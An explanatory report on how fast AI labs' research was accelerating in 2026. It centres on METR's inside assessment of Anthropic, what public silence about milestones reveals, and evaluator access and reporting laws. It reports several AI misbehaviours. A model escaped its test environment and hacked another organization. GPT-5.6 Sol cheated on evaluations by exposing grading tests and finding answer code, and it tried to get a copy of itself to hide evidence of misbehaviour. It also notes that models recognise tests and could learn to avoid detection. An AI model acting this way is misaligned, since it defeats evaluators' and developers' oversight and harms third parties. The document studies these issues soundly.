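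## An inside assessment of research speed at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR compared Anthropic's public statements about the speed of its research with what the company had written privately. Publicly, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Its private figures were so close to two that the true speed-up could have been above or below it. That mattered because Anthropic had said it would take further precautions at a factor of two.

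### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic set this threshold in its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company can reach it in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration", which requires three things:

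- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

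Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, a ninefold gain overall. At double that pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic clarified the definition in early April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording in the February version. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the late-April wording, which only required progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. By July, progress also had to be double the fastest earlier rate. If Anthropic would expect to gain 10 points a year without AI but had once sustained 12, the threshold would have risen from 20 points a year to 24.

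The stricter test makes sense because a lab that compares itself only with a slow period could mistake a return to normal for an acceleration. But the new wording took effect only a week before 15 July, the date as of which Anthropic assessed its models for its next risk report. Anthropic disclosed the change in a dedicated section of that report.

The company's plans for this threshold cover security, monitoring and testing, but not slowing down. For example, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them if other companies don't. Declaring the threshold met would therefore have required fairly little of Anthropic under its own policy, though regulators might have reacted.

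### The public and private versions of the August report

In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators, which would give earlier signs of progress.

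In April, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discussed leading indicators. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company told the public that these indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had since been "a key factor" in keeping up the faster pace.

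The private version allowed that the factor might exceed two. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

Suppose a bridge can carry 20 tonnes, and a driver has weighed his lorry at 19.7 tonnes on a scale that could be wrong by a tonne. He can truthfully tell the bridge keeper that the scale showed less than 20. But the keeper would make a better decision if he knew the exact reading and the scale's margin of error.

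METR wrote that the July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold, not that they probably had. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it yet.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and data on how staff used AI. They also saw measurements from training and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to analyze the data.

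METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table compares this judgment with the calculations behind it, which use AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score.

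| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

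METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also had to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose a lab's models usually gain one point a month. If they jump six points and then continue at the old rate, they will have gained 12 points after six months, the same as if the pace had doubled. After a year, the totals will be 18 points with the single jump and 24 with the doubled pace.

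Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to normal. Scores from newer internal models made that argument much weaker. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. An outsider could therefore have reasoned correctly from the public releases and still missed the acceleration.

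However, METR's baseline differed slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic seems to have progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress was 10% above the average for the period, a speed-up of 2 times the average would be only about 1.8 times the fastest rate.

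### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

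METR's guess leaves it unclear whether the threshold has been met. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. On a strict reading of the policy, that falls short of a doubling, but the 80% figure is too uncertain to settle the question.

Doubling the pace of progress would also require a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work, because progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text.

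Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a simple model in which the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour:

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour).

Doubling the rate at which algorithms improve therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also run out of good ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra estimated the necessary speed-up at around tenfold.

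Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, reporting that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. The match is not strong support, because Cotra called her own estimate very uncertain and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But someone who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that researchers were working less than twice as fast could have been wrong by a factor of five or more.

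### What Anthropic removed

At Anthropic's request, METR redacted most of its most informative evidence, including forecasts of how future models would score, an analysis of what might slow research down, and its reasons for thinking that AI was responsible for most of the continuing speed-up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the removed material.

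Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, repeated the company's argument that the details could help rivals speed up, but accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is believable, because rivals would like to know how a leading lab doubled its pace. But evidence that is useful to rivals could also be embarrassing to Anthropic, and readers can't tell whether the withheld evidence was. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

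The missing evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

Readers can check some of the AECI analysis against the chart that METR published, but they have to trust METR's judgment that the hidden evidence supported the same conclusion. They also have to trust its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding may matter more than the 1.9 figure because it concerns what happens next. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

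### Three versions of a securities filing

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its original filing, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

On 2 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR published its assessment and its review of the August report three days later. Anthropic told investors in a second amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

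| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Speed-up of less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's original filing | No current model designated as exceeding it |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic might meet it imminently |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausible that models had crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain |
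| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met it, based on expected progress |

The last two entries can both be true, though they appear to conflict. The system card concerned one model, while Anthropic based the later decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

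Using expectations makes sense for an early warning because benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after researchers have built the better models. Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Waiting for the scores could mean taking precautions a generation of models too late.

But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores, and Anthropic had removed forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. In the filing, the company did not name the models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when, so readers learned its decision without the evidence needed to judge it.

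The announcement was also easy to miss. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August risk report. Someone who followed the company's safety pages but not its securities filings could still have thought it had not met the threshold.

### Concealment, caution or honest doubt

Anthropic had grounds in August to doubt that it had crossed the threshold. Its private central estimate of the speed-up was below two, and most of the researchers who knew the evidence also thought it was probably below two. The AECI analysis that METR later published was compatible with a speed-up well under two. Nobody has shown that Anthropic believed it had crossed the threshold and told the public otherwise.

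Honest doubt explains why Anthropic did not declare the threshold met, but not why the public report left out that doubt. The company had already written that the factor might exceed two, and including that sentence in the public version would have given rivals almost nothing they could use. The omission is a mild understatement, but it concerned the only number the threshold depended on.

Other evidence makes it less likely that Anthropic planned to hide the acceleration. Brinsa notes that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. That month Anthropic also published an estimate of the speed-up, at least 1.5, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It also let METR publish the 1.97 figure from a private document, although it had the right to redact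 that figure.

Some of the delay in disclosure probably came from Anthropic not noticing the change. AECI scores had been rising faster since October 2025, but Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had missed an acceleration while it was happening.

The delay was still long compared with the pace of research. Sixteen weeks passed between 15 July and the day METR told the public that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold. At twice the old pace, research would progress as much in those sixteen weeks as it previously did in more than seven months.

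Outsiders had also been slow to believe what the labs were telling them. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz found their surprise odd, because people inside the labs had been warning loudly that progress was fast. The assessment persuaded people partly because it came from evaluators who had seen the company's data and did not work for it.

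### What Anthropic's figures can show about other labs

Anthropic's speed-up does not show how fast OpenAI or Google DeepMind is moving. METR's figure of 1.4 cannot replace an assessment of those companies, because METR calculated it to test the Anthropic result and had no comparable internal data for the others.

OpenAI's pretraining record suggests that Anthropic was not the only leading lab to speed up. Cotra and Denain found a turning point in that record in February 2026, four months after the change in Anthropic's scores. But pretraining loss measures something different from AECI, so the two records don't show that the labs sped up by the same amount.

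*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the three main companies all have thresholds for faster AI progress. Outsiders could in principle compare them, but they would need a common, fixed baseline. A lab whose pace rises by 40% a year will never observe a doubling if it compares each year only with the last, even though its pace nearly doubles every two years. One proposal is to measure every company against the past progress of the industry's leading models.

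Anthropic also chose to give METR access. A lab with a larger gap between its private and public estimates would have had more reason to refuse, so the small gap at Anthropic is weak evidence that the gaps at other labs are small.

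## How much a public milestone, or its absence, can tell outsiders

When a lab shows that its AI can do something new, outsiders learn that AI has reached that level, though it may have done so some time ago. When no lab announces an advance, they learn much less, because a lab may have made it and kept quiet. The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence that no lab has made the advance if labs usually announce what they achieve.

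### Canaries and if-then commitments

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed using milestones as "artificial canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of poisonous gas. Experts pick an event they want warning of, such as AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and list the advances that would probably have to come first. They draw arrows to show which advances would make others easier. An advance with many arrows leading out of it makes a good canary, because several others may soon follow it.

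A warning sign is useful only if people know how to respond to it. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, described "if-then commitments". If a model has a specified capability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and nobody has to take precautions before they are needed.

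Both proposals need somebody to know that the event has happened. With an internal model, that is usually the developer alone.

### Whether any event could serve as an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that no event would convince everyone that AGI was close. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought people held back because they feared looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected the signs of AGI to be more like the smoke, which people can always explain away.

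Yudkowsky's historical examples also bear on concealment. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges how close it is by what they know themselves. When Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago, physicists outside the project could still have believed that such a reactor was decades away.

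Experts may also choose the wrong milestone as a warning sign. Some people once thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were little use for anything else, so the match mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

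Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats despite both smoke and a ringing alarm. Grace thought that concern usually grows gradually, as evidence builds and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. The world took precautions over the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without a single moment when worrying about them became acceptable. She agreed that fear of looking foolish slows people down, but not that it paralyses them.

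If-then commitments avoid part of the problem Yudkowsky raised, because people agree on the response before the event and don't have to argue about its meaning afterwards. One reader of his essay similarly suggested that a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone might work if people had practised responding to it, just as people leave when an alarm rings partly because their schools drilled them to.

### The alarms of 2026

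In the summer of 2026, several events that might once have looked like alarms came within weeks of each other. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a software engineer declared a personal alarm more than three years after first considering it. By then, the engineer's employer had banned writing code by hand, and a lab had held back a model because of its dangerous capabilities. AI had also solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and a model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another organization.

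On 25 July Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period when technology advances too fast for people to follow. Eleven days later the science site Mapping Ignorance published *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), the AI critics Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that the summer's hacking incident mainly showed poor security, and that the mathematical results were less original than they looked. Their point about originality would be hard to extend to that November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But as Yudkowsky had predicted, some people saw marketing in the events that alarmed others.

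Grace's account fits what happened in November better. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed changed the minds of people who had followed the subject for years. Before the finding, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group of forecasters, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's whole staff of AI researchers before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explained in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that afterwards everyone in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Cotra concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

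Governments have also acted before experts agreed on how close AGI is. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. But officials were reacting to a specific weakness in the models' safeguards, which is easier to act on than a general sign that AI is advancing.

### Working out what silence means

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that a secret lab might already have powerful AI, but objected that his argument "doesn't seem probabilistic enough". Seeing no evidence of an advance should lower one's estimate of the probability that it has happened at least a little, and we can calculate by how much with simple arithmetic.

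Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a lab has made a certain advance in the past three months. In 1,000 cases like this, the lab would have made the advance in 200. The table compares labs that announce 90% of such advances within the same three months with labs that announce 30%.

| Cases out of 1,000 | Labs announce 90% | Labs announce 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Advance made and announced | 180 | 60 |
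| Advance made, lab silent | 20 | 140 |
| No advance, lab silent | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of an advance, given silence | 20 ÷ 820 = 2.4% | 140 ÷ 940 = 14.9% |

If *p* is the chance before the silence and *d* is the share of advances that labs announce in time, the chance afterwards is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Silence is more reassuring the more consistently labs announce their advances. If labs announced only 10% of the advances that speed up their own research, silence would be almost uninformative. An outsider who saw a 20% chance that a lab had made such an advance would lower that estimate only to 18% after hearing nothing.

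The calculation assumes that labs know what they have achieved and never announce advances they haven't made, and that outsiders notice every announcement. It also needs a sensible starting figure. Nobody has measured *d* for AI labs, but it would be close to 100% if unravelling worked perfectly.

Even a lab that announces every advance can leave outsiders in doubt for a while. Suppose its advances are equally likely to come in any of the quarter's 13 weeks, and it always waits six weeks to announce them, about as long as Anthropic waited with Mythos Preview. It would announce 7 in 13 of them, or 54%, before the quarter ended. Silence at the end of the quarter would then lower the chance that the lab had made an advance that quarter from 20% to only about 10%.

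Whether waiting longer helps depends on what the 30% means. If a lab with the advance had a fresh 30% chance of announcing it each quarter, a year of silence would lower the chance that the lab has it to just under 6%. If instead three labs in ten announce everything immediately and the other seven never announce anything, the chance would stay at 15% after the first silent quarter, however long outsiders waited.

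A government may mainly want to know whether any lab has made the advance. If each of five labs independently has a 20% chance of having made it, the chance that at least one has is 67%. If all five stay silent, that chance falls to 12% when labs announce 90% of advances, but only to 55% when they announce 30%, so a hidden advance would still be slightly more likely than not.

Silence can also raise the chance that a lab has made an important advance, if the lab stops publishing on a subject it used to write about. Suppose an outsider puts that chance at 20%, and that 70% of labs with such an advance go quiet, compared with 10% of labs without one. The lab's silence then raises the chance to 64%. Flerov reasoned this way when the American fission papers disappeared.

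If a firm's announcement of a capability milestone is true, it is much stronger evidence than silence. It shows that the firm reached the milestone, though the firm may have moved past it by the time the announcement is made. If the firm rarely announces its advances, outsiders can infer little about its capabilities from its silence.

### False alarms

False claims also make announcements weaker evidence. Suppose 5% of labs without the advance claim to have it, which adds 40 false claims in the 1,000 cases. If labs announce 90% of real advances, 180 of 220 claims are true, or 82%. If they announce 30%, 60 of 100 are true. The same number of false claims therefore makes announcements less reliable when the industry is secretive, because there are fewer true claims.

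Most false alarms about AI are probably accurate results that people read too much into. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A plan that relied on the index to detect AI able to replace such staff could have been triggered too early.

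Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger mismatch. He used benchmark trends to estimate how long a task a model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. His estimate was 33 times what OpenAI's internal data implied and 41 times what Google's implied. The benchmark and internal figures can both be right, because benchmark tasks are self-contained and real research is messier. But a warning about automated research should rely more on the internal data, which outsiders see only when a company publishes it.

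### Which milestones a firm can withhold

The signs that could give the earliest warning are also the easiest to withhold, because they first appear in a lab's own records. The table lists six kinds of milestone, starting with the easiest to hide.

| Milestone | What a firm must do to hide it | What it warns of | How late it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed | Say nothing | Faster advances ahead | About 9 to 13 months in the known cases |
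| Scores of internal models | Say nothing, or publish only some | Specific abilities, including dangerous ones | Weeks, or never |
| Published proofs | Give up the prestige | A minimum level of ability in one field | Unknown |
| Product releases | Give up the sales | Wide access to the ability | Usually months |
| Real-world incidents | Keep victims from finding out or talking | A danger that is already real | After the harm has begun |
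| Progress by open-weight developers | Nothing works, because others control it | Spread beyond the leading labs | Roughly 4 to 9 months behind the leader |

Research speed matters most to anyone worried about AI building better AI, and only the lab has the records. Each delay in the table is the time between a change of pace at OpenAI or Anthropic and the first detailed public account of it. Labs sometimes publish such data. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

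A lab can keep some control over test results even when outsiders run the tests. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR said that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Proofs and releases are harder to withhold because they bring prestige and money. But releases come late, and the best-known public chart of AI progress lags even further behind. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the chart covers only public models, and METR may take some time to measure a new one or may skip it.

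Incidents are harder to hide because other people notice them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing their safety. But a company can try to keep an incident quiet if the damage stays inside its own systems, and a victim may not realize that an AI was responsible.

Open-weight developers let anyone download their models, so outsiders can test them without the leading labs' permission. If Anthropic's internal models were 10 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese model in July 2026, that lead equals almost nine months of progress at the industry's older pace, or four to five months at Anthropic's faster one. So when an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of capability, a better-funded leader has probably been there for some time. This isn't certain, because a smaller developer can specialize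 and get ahead in one field.

### When the lab itself cannot tell

A lab can fail to disclose an advance because its tests missed it. Suppose a lab notices only half of its important advances and announces 90% of those. Outsiders would hear of 45% of the advances. If they had thought there was a 20% chance that the lab had made one, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 12%. From outside, an honest lab with poor tests looks much like a secretive one. A law that made labs report what they knew would not reveal the advances they had missed.

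Tests fail in this way when they become too easy. The problem has affected METR's *time horizon* measure. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. AI Frontiers noted that GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours in August 2025. By early 2026 METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that in January she had guessed the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's range for an existing model was wider than Cotra's range for the best model at the end of the year, partly because hers was meant to cover only 60% of outcomes.

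GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure because it cheated. In some tasks it hid code in its submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it dug out source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
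| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied on scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. That was reasonable, but an evaluator who relies on the trend can't detect a model that departs from it.

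METR's time horizon chart seems to track the pace of progress better than the level any one model has reached. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the chart to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time of the best time horizon changed by less than 10% in every version. But individual time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR had timed unusually fast or slow people. If time horizons double every four months, an error that size would move the date when models crossed a fixed threshold by almost five months.

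Models can also recognize tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and in incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this, but it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A lab whose model passes every test therefore can't tell from the results alone whether the model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, just as outsiders can't tell whether a silent lab has made no advance or is concealing one.

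Building better tests is slow and expensive. Some evaluators told Axios that labs now gave them days with a new model instead of weeks. Chris Canal, who runs an evaluation company, said a client wanted a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

In November 2026, METR extended the range of its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that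 needed judgment than at coding. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, so for now people have to write the harder tests themselves.

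## Sources of warning that do not depend on a company's choice

Outsiders have ways to learn about an advance before a lab announces it. Regulators can demand reports, evaluators can work inside the company, employees can disclose what they know, and analysts can estimate how much computing power the lab has. But labs still control much of this information, because they write the reports that regulators read and can redact parts of what evaluators publish.

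### Legal duties to report on internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of those internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar requirement.

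The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage serious risks, and one way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model they put on the European market. Charnock and colleagues note that the report must cover the company's own use of the model, including its use in developing and evaluating other models.

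| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | Quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments | Quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments | A report on each model put on the market |
| Who can read it | Officials | Officials | Officials, with a public summary in some cases |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
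| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These rules cover risks more fully than capabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models. A company could tell California that it had assessed its newest model and found the risk low, without mentioning that the model had doubled the speed of the company's research.

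Some internal models fall outside the rules. California's quarterly reporting duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence, the lab outsiders know least about, is exempt because it sells nothing. The European report is due when a model goes on the market, which may never happen with an internal model.

Quarterly reports can also arrive late. If a lab finishes a model the day after filing a report, officials may not hear of it for another 90 days. At the industry's older pace of 14 ECI points a year, that delay would leave about 3.5 points of progress unreported. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, it would be about 6.6 points, more than the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models.

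SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. In Grossman's model, a similar ban on lying was enough to make sellers disclose everything. But Grossman's buyers knew that each seller had something to disclose. Californians often don't know that an internal model exists, and they can't use public-records requests to see the quarterly summaries, which the law exempts.

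That secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the California law has worked. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly report on serious incidents, but it must anonymize the companies' details.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic's risk reports and system cards run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He was explaining why labs should let outside evaluators work inside them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took his remark as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

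Anthropic has since given METR what it calls employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

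OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access on 12 September. The agreements that OpenAI signed with four organizations in November fall short of that promise, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each organization has a limited assignment, and three of them show how much the terms vary:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
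|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Its own conclusions, with redactions that Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff, over four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the trial-and-error stage of training | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
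| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has agreed not to publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the findings.

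The condition matters because some evidence is unwritten and known only to staff. METR learned from interviews that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the faster progress. Under Apollo's terms, the company could have stopped METR from publishing that disagreement. However, readers can tell from a public refusal that something is missing, whereas doctors reading about antidepressants had no way of knowing.

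According to Apollo's account of the agreement, OpenAI says it will not have material removed from its assessors' reports merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, which may include the evidence behind an unfavourable finding. The four assessments also concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they may reveal that a model works against its developers without revealing how fast OpenAI's research is progressing.

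Evaluators have already found things that companies' announcements left out. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that METR's August investigation showed the Hugging Face hack to be much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. Two of them campaign against building superhuman AI, so they had no reason to be generous to OpenAI, but METR did the investigation. The inside assessment of Anthropic, despite its redactions, also gave outsiders their first detailed account of the company's faster research.

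Evaluators take time, however. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows that its reviews of parts of Anthropic's February and August risk reports came out on 8 May and 5 November, about three months after each report. A finding about current models could be a generation out of date by the time it appears.

A company can also influence what an evaluator says about the whole industry. For its spring 2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote each company a private report, and each could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. If three companies approved publishing an embarrassing result and the fourth refused, the fourth might look safest.

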